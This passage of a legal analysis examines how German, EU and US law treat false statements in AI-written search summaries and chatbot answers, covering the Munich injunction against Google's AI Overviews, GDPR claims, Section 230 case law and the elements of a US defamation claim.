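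On 2 February the publisher and a subsidiary, which the first overview also named, sent Google a lawyer's letter with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced similar accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, other versions of the overview had appeared with a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts.

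Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer, because a search engine automatically displays other people's information, and that nobody had notified it of an obvious infringement. It said it could not know whether the publisher had links to the other firms, and that the complaint did not explain why the remaining accusations were false. It also submitted reviews from customers who complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified reminders and changes of name. It argued that there was no risk of repetition and no urgency, because the disputed text had disappeared when the system revised it through machine learning.

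### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court's theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. The judges held Google liable as a direct infringer because the overview was Google's own content. The overview began by answering the query with a yes, evaluated the results in its own words, and arranged them under headings for the features of the scam and the steps a reader could take. None of the linked pages had that structure. Most importantly, the overview contained accusations that no linked page made. The court attributed the overview to Google because Google had introduced the AI system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

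The 2018 ruling on search results did not help Google. The judges accepted that Google cannot easily investigate a third party's web page, but it can compare its own summary with the pages behind it. They also thought people could manage without AI summaries, because ordinary links already make the large amount of online information usable. The overview differed from the suggested search terms in the autocomplete ruling because it had answered a question instead of helping to form one.

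The court added that some victims would have no remedy if Google only had to act on obvious infringements. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation, and they could not sue Google if establishing that the accusation was false took some investigation.

Google argued that the text was visibly written by AI, that users know they must not trust AI blindly, and that they can check the linked pages. The overview carried the heading "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI), and a three-dot menu opened further information about the source. The court replied that a speaker does not escape liability because others could discover the error. It compared people who read an overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German courts protect if a headline makes sense by itself. The overview was a complete statement with no hint that its content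 might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

A clearer warning might weaken the point about missing hints, but it would not rebut the court's argument that a speaker remains responsible even if the reader can check the statement.

Free speech did not protect Google either. The court classified the general accusation of running a scam as an opinion, which German law normally protects strongly. But it gave this protection little weight because an algorithm generated the opinion and it reflected no one's conviction, and because it rested on false facts.

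The judges said that Google might be required to check an overview only after someone complains about it, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. They refused to limit the duty to obvious infringements. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comment by an intellectual-property law firm, suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship, because they would have to compare each disputed answer with its sources.

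### An injunction and no damages

The order forbids Google to repeat eight accusations against the publisher and seven against its subsidiary, as they appeared in the two overviews. Each violation can cost Google up to 250,000 euros. The court issued the order even though the text had disappeared, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the accusations again. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany.

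The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. It refused to ban the statement linking them to a certain debt-collection company, because they had not shown that it was false and the court did not think it was damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The court also refused to ban the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions by dubious means, because it found that statement in neither overview. This looks like an oversight, since the last sentence of the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, uses almost those words. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

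The judgment is a preliminary injunction, and the publishers did not ask for damages. In these urgent proceedings they only had to make their account credible, partly through a sworn statement, and did not have to show that Google was careless. To get compensation, they would have to bring a separate action and prove fault and lost business. Their best evidence would be that Google's search still produced similar accusations eight days after their letter. Section 824 of the Civil Code would also help them, because it covers false factual claims that endanger someone's credit or livelihood if the person who spread them should have known they were false.

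The roofing firm would therefore have a good chance of getting an injunction in Munich. To recover damages for orders it lost before complaining to Google, it would have to show that a careful search company would have caught the mistake without being told, for example by automatically checking whether the cited article named the firm.

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December. The Munich Higher Regional Court is the final court of appeal in preliminary proceedings, so the Federal Court of Justice can rule on AI summaries only if one of these disputes goes through a full trial. Google could bring that about, because German procedure lets the target of a preliminary injunction make the other side file a full action.

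### The Hamburg and Frankfurt decisions

The Hamburg Regional Court had already attributed a chatbot's words to its provider. Grok, which the company xAI operates on the social network X, had replied to a user that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign organisation financed by donations. On 23 September 2025, the court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim. It held that xAI had adopted the statement by publishing it on Grok's account.

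This was also a preliminary order, made without a hearing and with brief reasons, so it is weaker authority than the Munich judgment. The facts were simpler because Grok's reply was a public post under the chatbot's own name, with no search results below it. xAI could therefore hardly argue that readers would take it for someone else's statement.

Two weeks earlier, the Frankfurt Regional Court had dealt with a medical AI Overview under competition law. A group of surgeons complained about an answer to the query "penis enlargement". The answer said that surgeons sever the part of the penis inside the body and move it outside, when they cut only the ligaments that hold it. The surgeons feared that this would frighten patients away. Heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that they relied on the German ban on abusing a dominant market position.

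The surgeons lost on the facts. The court found the statement "ultimately not false" in context because the overview's next bullet points described the ligament procedure correctly, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. The judges still thought a false overview could in principle be an unreasonable obstruction of another business, and they wanted particularly strict standards for health information.

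The two reports disagree about whether the court treated the overview as Google's own statement. According to heise, the court did not decide. PPC Land interprets the ruling as rejecting Google's argument that the text was merely other people's information, and quotes the court's description of the overview as a "self-generated 'conglomerate'" produced by Google's own techniques. Perhaps the judges doubted Google's defence but did not rule on it because the claim failed anyway.

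The Frankfurt and Munich approaches to context are compatible. The correction to the medical overview appeared in its next lines, whereas a reader of the scam accusation would have had to open the links and notice that they concerned someone else. The roofing firm could try a competition-law claim against Google, but not against a small search company without a dominant position.

### The opposite view in Berlin

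Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II described the same kind of text very differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that when users asked for cheap imitations, AI summaries named its brands and linked to sellers of such products. The published judgment omits the search engine's name, but according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), both cases concerned Google's AI Overviews.

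The Berlin judges held that Google had only created a new format for search results. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees the links and preview images and does not expect Google to write content of its own, so Google does not have to distance itself from the text. They also held that Google does not control the content, which depends on what others have published and which of those publications match the query.

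The difference arises partly because the perfume company relied mainly on trademark law, which applies only if a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication. A search engine can write a sentence about a perfume without advertising it. The company also said expressly that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice. Nobody claimed that the summaries had invented anything, since the linked pages did compare the imitations with the brands.

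But the Berlin reasoning on users and control does conflict with Munich's, and its view of control is less convincing. Google chooses the model, the instructions and the cases in which a summary appears, even though it does not decide in advance what each summary will contain. In a copyright case published in the state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), a different chamber of the Munich court had held that the operators of a language model control its outputs and are liable for them. In that chamber's view, a user can take over control by provoking an output, but not with a simple prompt. A company's name followed by "scam" is a very simple prompt, and Google itself had suggested the word "scam".

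The Berlin view of users is harder to dismiss, because many people probably do understand an AI Overview as a digest of websites. But they would also expect its claims to be on those websites, and in the Munich case the claims were not there.

### The thin line between a snippet and a summary

Search engines have always processed what they display. They rank pages, choose a few lines from each as a snippet and sometimes show an extract in a box at the top. Grünecker asks why the provider should become the author when software turns the same information into continuous prose.

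The Munich judgment gives two main reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement, and they differ in how much they make Google liable for. The first is that the overview uses its own words and structure. That reasoning would cover almost every summary, including one that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake. The second is that the overview contains claims no source makes, which would make Google liable only for what its system added. The court applied the first reason to accusations that may have come from customer reviews, such as the failure to unlock digital content. It held that Google had adopted these too because it had reworded them, and that Google had to show they were true.

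This is the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reports that a consumer authority has sued the roofing firm. Google is an indirect infringer if a search snippet quotes the report, but on the Munich reasoning it is a direct infringer if its AI summary paraphrases the report. Readers learn the same falsehood either way, and the firm can sue the newspaper in both cases, so the court's argument about a gap in protection does not apply. An appeal court could uphold the result but limit the rule to claims that the cited pages do not support.

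Such a rule would also suit translation. When a browser translates a foreign newspaper's report about the firm, the reader takes the text as the newspaper's statement in another language, and the translation keeps the newspaper's structure. A faithful translation, like a snippet, should therefore not count as the provider's own statement. If the software turns "the firm sued" into "the firm was sued for fraud", the provider has introduced the accusation, and only the provider could have prevented it. Hosting immunity would not protect the provider against the patient in the dosage example either, since she supplied the label but not the wrong dose.

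Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's statement could greatly expand liability and encourage overly restrictive moderation. A search company that risks an injunction over any harsh sentence might stop summarising complaints about businesses, even justified ones, and people would then not find warnings about real scams in its summaries.

The Munich judges answered that Google had claimed but not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible. A reader who gets no summary could still find the warnings through the ordinary links. heise reported that Google had cut summaries to less than one percent of queries on some sensitive subjects, although almost all the health questions that researchers entered in September 2026 produced a summary.

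An injunction is also less of a burden than people who fear expanded liability suggest. Google has to pay fines only if it is at fault for a repetition, and it can block summaries for the few queries that cause trouble. Xu and colleagues also showed that software can compare a summary with its sources. The objection is stronger against liability for damages without notice, which the Munich court did not impose, because even a careful provider cannot find every false sentence before someone reads it.

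Grünecker also cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as having authored everything their models produce. The code is weak support for an argument about civil liability, because it is not binding and deals with transparency and risk management. The Munich court found that the EU's AI Act does not affect existing civil remedies.

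### Data protection and the *Russmedia* ruling

An individual can sometimes avoid the dispute about authorship by relying on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over information about them regardless of who wrote it first. Companies do not have these rights, so neither the Munich publishers nor a roofing company could use the GDPR this way. A roofer who trades under his own name could, as could a company's owner if the summary named him.

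The GDPR's duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires the data to be accurate. Articles 16 and 17 let the person the data describes demand correction or erasure, and article 82 entitles them to compensation for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data in its results. The case for treating a company as a controller seems at least as strong when its own model writes sentences about a named person.

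The Court of Justice decided on 2 December 2025, in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), whether a data controller can still rely on hosting immunity. In 2018, an unknown person used a Romanian classifieds website to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

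Removing the advertisement so promptly would normally have protected a host. But the court held that Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers, partly because Russmedia's terms allowed it to reuse advertisements for its own purposes. It also held that hosting immunity does not excuse a controller's breaches of the GDPR. Before publication, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies.

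The ruling concerned the older e-Commerce Directive, but the result should be the same under the Digital Services Act, which also leaves data protection law unaffected. An operator that published a stranger's text cannot use the immunity, so a provider whose own system wrote the text is unlikely to be able to use it either.

Whether AI providers must check every summary in advance is less certain. In *Russmedia*, the Court of Justice imposed that duty on a marketplace and only for sensitive data, which does not include an accusation of fraud. The Court has been more lenient with search engines. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), it held that a person who wants Google to remove a search result as inaccurate must supply evidence that a significant part of the information is manifestly wrong, and that Google does not have to investigate the facts itself. An AI provider would ask for the same treatment.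 The claimant could reply, as the Munich court did about the German rules, that this leniency makes sense for pages written by others but not for a text that the provider can compare with its own sources.

In 2024 the German broadcaster SWR reported that Microsoft's Copilot, which answers questions with the help of web searches, had described the journalist Martin Bernklau as a convicted child abuser. Bernklau had reported on criminal trials for years, and Copilot had apparently attributed an offender's crimes to him. Prosecutors declined to act because no human had written the text. After a Bavarian data protection authority contacted Microsoft, the false answers disappeared briefly and then returned.

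In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also contained true details, including his home town and the number of his children. After OpenAI connected ChatGPT to web search, the accusation no longer appeared, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

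Providers often answer such complaints by pointing to their warnings. In 2024 a task force of the European data protection authorities rejected this answer, stating that transparency about errors does not by itself satisfy the duty of accuracy. Providers also often explain that a language model only computes probable words. That makes correction difficult, but the provider can still block answers about the person. However, a block also removes true information that others may have a legitimate interest in finding.

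In response to either complaint, a data protection authority could order changes and impose fines, but it could not award the victim compensation. For that, he has to sue under article 82 and prove actual harm. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but German awards can be very low. In 2024 the Federal Court of Justice suggested about 100 euros for someone who had only lost control of his data in a leak at Facebook. A false accusation of murder or child abuse should lead to a much higher award, and a sole trader who can show that customers cancelled because of a summary could also claim his lost profit.

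## Section 230 and AI-written answers in the United States

American courts also have to decide who wrote a false statement, but more depends on the answer under Section 230 than in Munich. Unlike the EU's hosting immunity, Section 230 protects a company even after it learns that content is illegal. In *Espinha v. Elite Universe* (2025), one of about 30 rulings in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, a California court protected a website that refused to remove scam accusations, although the user who posted them had reportedly agreed to their removal. If the statute covered AI summaries, the roofing firm in the false-accusation example could report the falsehood to the search company repeatedly and still have no claim against it.

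### Whom the statute protects, and from which claims

Section 230's central provision bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of "any information provided by another information content provider". Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* gives the usual example of someone who defames a person on Facebook. The person who wrote the post is liable, but Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

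A company that relies on this sentence must show that it provides such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information. The Northern District of California, a federal trial court, said in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that the company bears this burden. A claimant can therefore survive an early request for dismissal by alleging facts that cast doubt on one of these conditions.

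Search engines and online translators easily meet the first condition. The statute's definitions also cover suppliers of software that can "digest" or "translate" content. An app that works entirely on the user's phone is a harder case, because the service must give several users access to a server. But in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that antivirus software that fetched its updates from a server met this requirement.

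A defamation claim always treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and a negligence claim does so if the duty it alleges amounts to checking or removing other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of three young men who died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because their claim was about the feature's design, not anyone's post. The patient in the dosage example could make the same argument about an app that lacks a dosing check.

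Most disputes about AI will depend on who provided the information. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be content providers of the same sentence, and a search company cannot avoid that status by showing that a newspaper also contributed.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

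In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a website can make minor changes to users' content, such as correcting a comma, without losing its Section 230 immunity. The site matched people who wanted to share a home. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it filtered the listings by their answers. It also let them add comments in their own words. Fair-housing groups sued for discrimination.

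The court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com therefore had no immunity for its required questions and its filter, but was immune for the comments. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski explained that, for example, a website keeps its immunity if it trims a user's message for length, but loses it if it deletes "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork", because that edit creates the libel.

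The same opinion protects "neutral tools", so an ordinary search engine does not contribute to discrimination when someone uses it to look for a white roommate. Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, points out that the judges used the phrase five times without defining it and that no court has defined it since. He thinks the idea is incoherent because no tool is neutral.

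Courts have usually treated a tool as neutral if the harmful content came entirely from users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued a website that had recommended discussion groups to her son and notified him of replies. He died after buying drugs through a contact he had made there. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a dating app had matched an underage boy with men who assaulted him. The Ninth Circuit found both companies immune because their software worked the same way whatever people wrote.

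### Advertisements that Meta's software rewrote

The rulings most relevant to AI-written answers concern fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019, Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, found that his name and face were being used in advertisements for cryptocurrency scams. He sued Meta in California. A state court dismissed his claim in 2022, mainly under Section 230, but he amended it and the case moved to federal court.

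In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts dismissed only part of the amended claim. Forrest alleged that Meta's software mixed pictures, text and sound into finished advertisements, partly with generative AI, and favoured the versions that viewers were most likely to click. Pitts held that the parties had a factual dispute about whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal. He did not find that Forrest's allegations were true or that Meta had lost its immunity. The claims for negligence and for misuse of Forrest's likeness went ahead, while Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the failure-to-warn claim among those Pitts dismissed. Goldman thinks the judge was too generous to a complaint that never clearly explained how the tools worked.

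Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court considered more detailed allegations in *Bouck v. Meta* (24 March 2026), which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length. Investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on ads for fake investment groups. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's tools to produce at least 86 variations of ads featuring one Wall Street strategist. One of the tools, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text.

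When a Reuters reporter asked Meta's AI advertising tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns", it added lines of its own, including an invitation to stop living from paycheck to paycheck by using "our proven system". Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without a scammer's idea, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that Section 230 protects a company when it arranges what users provide, but not when it creates the information itself.

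On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth*, in which financial advisers complained that scammers had used their names and photographs in similar advertisements. The advisers alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, so Section 230 protected Meta. They amended their complaint, and in May Meta asked Seeborg to dismiss the amended version too, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

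*Bouck* suggests that a search company has a weak claim to immunity for fabricated statements in its model's output. Scammers had at least asked Meta's tool for a dishonest advertisement, whereas the people who searched for the roofing firm had not asked for an accusation, and no newspaper had accused the firm. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on allegations that Meta had not yet had a chance to disprove, and other courts do not have to follow it.

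The investors did not win either. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Seeborg dismissed their case on 11 June. The argument that Meta had helped to write the false statements had defeated its immunity, but it also meant that the suit was about false statements that led people to buy shares. A federal statute bars class actions of that kind under state law. Roommates.com also won eventually, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that fair-housing law does not govern the choice of a roommate.

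The patient faces a similar dilemma. To get past Section 230, she has to argue that the provider's own software wrote the wrong dose. The provider can then call the translation its own expression and rely on *Winter* (the mushroom-book case) and the First Amendment.

### Recommendations as a platform's own speech

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) goes further than the advertisement cases, because TikTok had not altered the video at issue. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's algorithm had recommended the video on her For You Page, a personalised feed. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claim over the recommendation.

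The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided that same summer, in which the Supreme Court described a platform's selection of posts as expressive activity that the First Amendment can protect. They concluded that if the selection is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by another. On that view, an AI summary is clearly the search company's own speech, since the company both selects the material and writes the sentences.

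A footnote in *Anderson* may help search companies defend showing other people's videos in search results, but it does not help a company whose software wrote the text. The court stressed that TikTok had recommended the video without any request from the child, and it suggested that a video she had found through the search function might have been treated differently. AI summaries also follow a search, but the footnote concerns who chose to show another person's video.

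Most other appeals courts disagree with *Anderson*. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts *Anderson* with *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which the Second Circuit protected algorithms that suggested Hamas's posts to users. The Fourth Circuit sided with Facebook in a similar case in 2025. Someone suing a search company does better to rely on *Roommates.com*, which courts accept much more widely and which is enough if the model added the falsehood.

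### From a quoted snippet to an invented claim

No single answer covers everything an AI tool produces, because outputs differ in how much of their content comes from somebody else. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, quotes the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who expects immunity to survive where a system extracts quotations, snippets or sources, and to fail where it generates something new. The case law suggests the following scale for the examples.

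| Output | Source of the harmful content | Immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Search snippet that quotes a newspaper's false report | The newspaper | Yes |
| Faithful translation of the same report | The newspaper | Probably |
| AI summary that accurately paraphrases the report | The newspaper, in the provider's words | Disputed |
| AI summary that attaches one firm's lawsuit to another firm | The software | Probably not |
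| Translation that changes the dose on a label | The software | Probably not |
| AI summary with an accusation that no page contains | The software | Very unlikely |

Section 230 protects even some misleading snippets. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a Google snippet in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before the name of his lawsuit. The two came from neighbouring entries in a list of Texas cases, and he had nothing to do with the indecency case. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit found Google immune, even though its software had shortened the page and Google had left the snippet up after he complained.

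Google would cite that ruling against the roofing firm, because the software in that case also joined a name to an unrelated accusation. But the snippet only reproduced parts of a page in their original order, so readers had to infer the false accusation themselves, whereas a summary with the sentence "a consumer authority sued the firm for fraud" states it outright. In *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), another case in Goldman's roundup, a California court treated a data broker as a content provider of the dossiers it had compiled about people from many sources.

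Paraphrase is the most evenly balanced case. A faithful paraphrase repeats the newspaper's mistake and adds nothing to what makes it defamatory, so under *Roommates.com* the provider should stay immune. *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) supports this view. The Ninth Circuit rejected a locksmith's argument that Yelp's star rating for his business was Yelp's own statement, because Yelp had only combined its users' ratings into one figure. The argument against immunity is that the statute includes the words "in part", and every word of a paraphrase comes from the provider's model. Goldman reads *Bouck* as possibly withdrawing protection from any output that is not a verbatim copy.

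The *Roommates.com* test is better because it assigns liability according to the source of the harm. The Munich court also held Google responsible for rewording other people's statements, but an American court should not, because Congress meant injured people to sue whoever made the accusation.

A summary can still add something to a faithful paraphrase, such as the "yes" that opened the Munich overview. In two 2025 Missouri cases, state senators had added their own captions when reposting a false claim about a shooting, and the judge denied them immunity for the captions. The same reasoning would deny a search company immunity for a "yes" that no source supplied.

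### Translation as a conduit

Translation providers have their own argument, because Congress listed "translate" in Section 230 among the functions of the software suppliers it meant to protect, next to "transmit", "forward" and "cache". They can argue that a translator is a conduit, carrying a text from one language to another as a telephone company carries a voice. Goldman stresses that Section 230 protects conduits as fully as it protects websites that host content.

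In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), honest locksmiths complained that search engines displayed scam competitors on their maps. Some scammers had given only vague locations, so the software had to choose where to put the pin. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that turning written information into a point on a map did not make the search engines content providers, even where the point was only approximate. Translation software also has to choose when a word has several possible translations, as the English word "search" does in Spanish.

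This should protect a provider whose browser accurately translates a foreign newspaper's lie about the roofing firm. The ordinary meaning of "translate" covers languages, although in 1996 the word may well have meant converting one computer format into another.

The patient's label, however, was correct. The list of functions helps to identify which companies the statute protects, but not which information comes from somebody else. The scam locksmiths had supplied the misleading information themselves, whereas only the app's provider supplied "twice a day". Her case is closer to Kozinski's example of the missing "not". His editor meant to turn an innocent message into a libel and the app's provider meant no harm, but the definition of a content provider depends on responsibility for creating the information and does not mention intent. Facebook would have had the same difficulty if the construction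 worker whose "good morning" it translated as "attack them" had sued it in an American court.

A lawyer quoted by Nolan describes another route to immunity. Courts have protected software that applies the same neutral rules to all users' input, so a company might claim the same protection for a language model. In those cases, though, the harmful content was already in what users wrote. A translation app also treats every label alike, but if it gives a dose that was not on the original label, that dose did not come from the user.

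### Arguments for wider immunity

The two legislators who wrote Section 230 say it does not give generative AI immunity. Senator Ron Wyden has said that it protects companies that host and organise users' speech, but does not shield them from the consequences of their own products. Brown reports that Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, agrees that it does not cover chatbots. Judges give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote, but their reading also fits the text.

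In February 2023, at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that AI now generates poetry and polemics. He suggested that such content goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" and is therefore unprotected. The remark was part of a question, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, though people often cite the remark as a sign of how the Court would rule. Gorsuch took his verbs from the statute's list, so a search company can argue that summarizing web pages is digesting them. That argument is reasonable for an accurate summary, but it does not cover a claim that appears on none of the pages.

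Jess Miers, a law professor, has made the fullest case for protecting AI-written answers under Section 230. In a 2023 essay she compared ChatGPT with autocomplete and search snippets. In each, the user sets the task and the software predicts what fits, using material that other people have written. She feared that without immunity, only companies able to afford the lawsuits would offer such tools. Her argument is strongest where the user is to blame. Reason quotes her view that companies should not be liable when they took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. In the same article, Goldman suggests that courts might see the model and the user as co-creators, a status for which courts have no clear precedent.

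None of the three hypothetical claimants manipulated anything. The original reason for the immunity also fits their cases poorly. In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress wanted companies to be able to moderate users' posts without taking on that risk, but a provider that checks its own model's output is not moderating users' posts.

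The worry about cost is more serious, but a search company without immunity would still be liable only if the claimant proved the other elements of the claim. Immunity should therefore not cover statements in the output that are not in the source.

### Untested in court, and the bills in Congress

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI summary or a chatbot's answer, and Crowell & Moring still called the question one of first impression in August 2026. A suit over AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, could lead to a ruling. After the Justice Department released unredacted files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a victim sued both the government and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*. According to the complaint, AI Mode displayed a victim's full name and email address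 and made a link for contacting her (The Hans India's *Epstein Survivors Sue Google Over Alleged AI Data Exposure*). Google's position is much stronger there than it would be against the roofing firm, because the details were real and others had published them. The claimants have to argue that Google made its own contribution by collecting those details into an answer with a working link.

Other cases have not resolved the question. Character.AI did not plead Section 230 in the *Garcia* case, according to a researcher who worked on the claimants' side and spoke to Nolan. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let a defamation suit over Google's chatbot proceed but left its novel issues open, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tran suggests that AI companies avoid the issue because, when they can win on other grounds, they have little to gain from risking a ruling against them on immunity. Many of the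 first chatbot suits rest on theories that do not depend on Section 230, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

Defendants now have less to gain from pleading Section 230. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeals against rulings that had denied it protection from several claims (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A company that loses on Section 230 at the start of a case must usually wait until the end to appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits over what their users say. The ruling makes people harmed by an AI summary more likely to get a settlement, but it also makes an early appeal decision on AI less likely. State courts can also differ. Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This,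 Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230*, says that in April Massachusetts's highest court severely limited the immunity in that state, and perhaps eliminated it.

A case that goes past the first stage also exposes the company's records. On the same day as the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the judge in *Forrest* penalised Meta for failing to keep data on how its software had altered the scam advertisements. He called this gross negligence, because any large social media company would know that such data are central to Section 230. At trial, if the delivery records are incomplete, the court will presume that an advertisement included every alteration Meta's software had prepared for it. A search company could expect similar treatment if it foresaw a lawsuit and still kept no record of what its model added to the retrieved pages.

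Congress could settle the matter. In 2023 Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. Its wording was broad enough to cover a faithful translation of someone else's lie. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. In December 2025 a group of senators from both parties, including Durbin, proposed repealing all of Section 230 after two years. Repeal would expose search companies to claims over ordinary snippets, but it would change little for the patient, whose provider probably has no immunity now.

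## What a defamation claim over an AI answer must prove

Even where Section 230 does not protect the search company, the roofing firm in the false-accusation example must prove defamation, meaning that the company published a false statement that damaged the firm's reputation. The law professor Eugene Volokh had counted nine defamation suits against AI companies in American courts by July 2026, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, and no claimant appears to have won at trial.

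The details differ between states, but an American claimant generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact, that the statement was about the claimant, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that the claimant suffered harm.

### The statement, its subject and its readers

"A consumer authority sued the firm for fraud" is a statement of fact, because court records can show that it is false. An opinion, such as a remark that the firm charges too much, usually cannot support a claim. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court required a private claimant to prove falsity when a newspaper had written about a matter of public concern. The roofing firm could prove falsity with a letter from the authority stating that it had not sued the firm for fraud.

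The firm can also easily show that the statement is about it, because the summary names it. If another local firm shared its name and the summary did not distinguish the two, the claimant would have to show that readers reasonably took the accusation to be about his firm, for instance because the search page displayed his address beside the summary.

In defamation law, publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the claimant. An owner who finds an accusation in an AI answer by searching for his own firm has not yet shown publication, but a customer's screenshot of that answer does show it.

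American courts traditionally presumed harm when a statement accused someone of misconduct in business, a rule known as defamation per se. The Supreme Court limited that rule in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). If the statement concerned a public matter, a claimant who proves only negligence must now also prove actual injury. This includes distress and damage to reputation as well as lost money.

*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) involved a mistake much like the one about the roofing firm. A credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy, after a 17-year-old employee of the agency attributed the bankruptcy of one of the contractor's former workers to the contractor itself. The Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without proof of actual malice because a confidential report to five subscribers was not a matter of public concern.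 A search company would reply that consumer fraud is a matter of public concern and that anyone can call up its summary. The roofing firm should therefore be ready to prove that customers cancelled orders.

### Negligence and actual malice

The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Reckless disregard requires that the defendant had serious doubts about the statement's truth, and neither form of actual malice requires ill will toward the claimant. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

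Under *Gertz*, states can set their own standard for private claimants as long as they require some fault, and most have chosen negligence. Some people are public figures only for statements about a controversy they have joined. A roofer known mainly to his customers is probably a private claimant, because advertising does not usually make a business a public figure.

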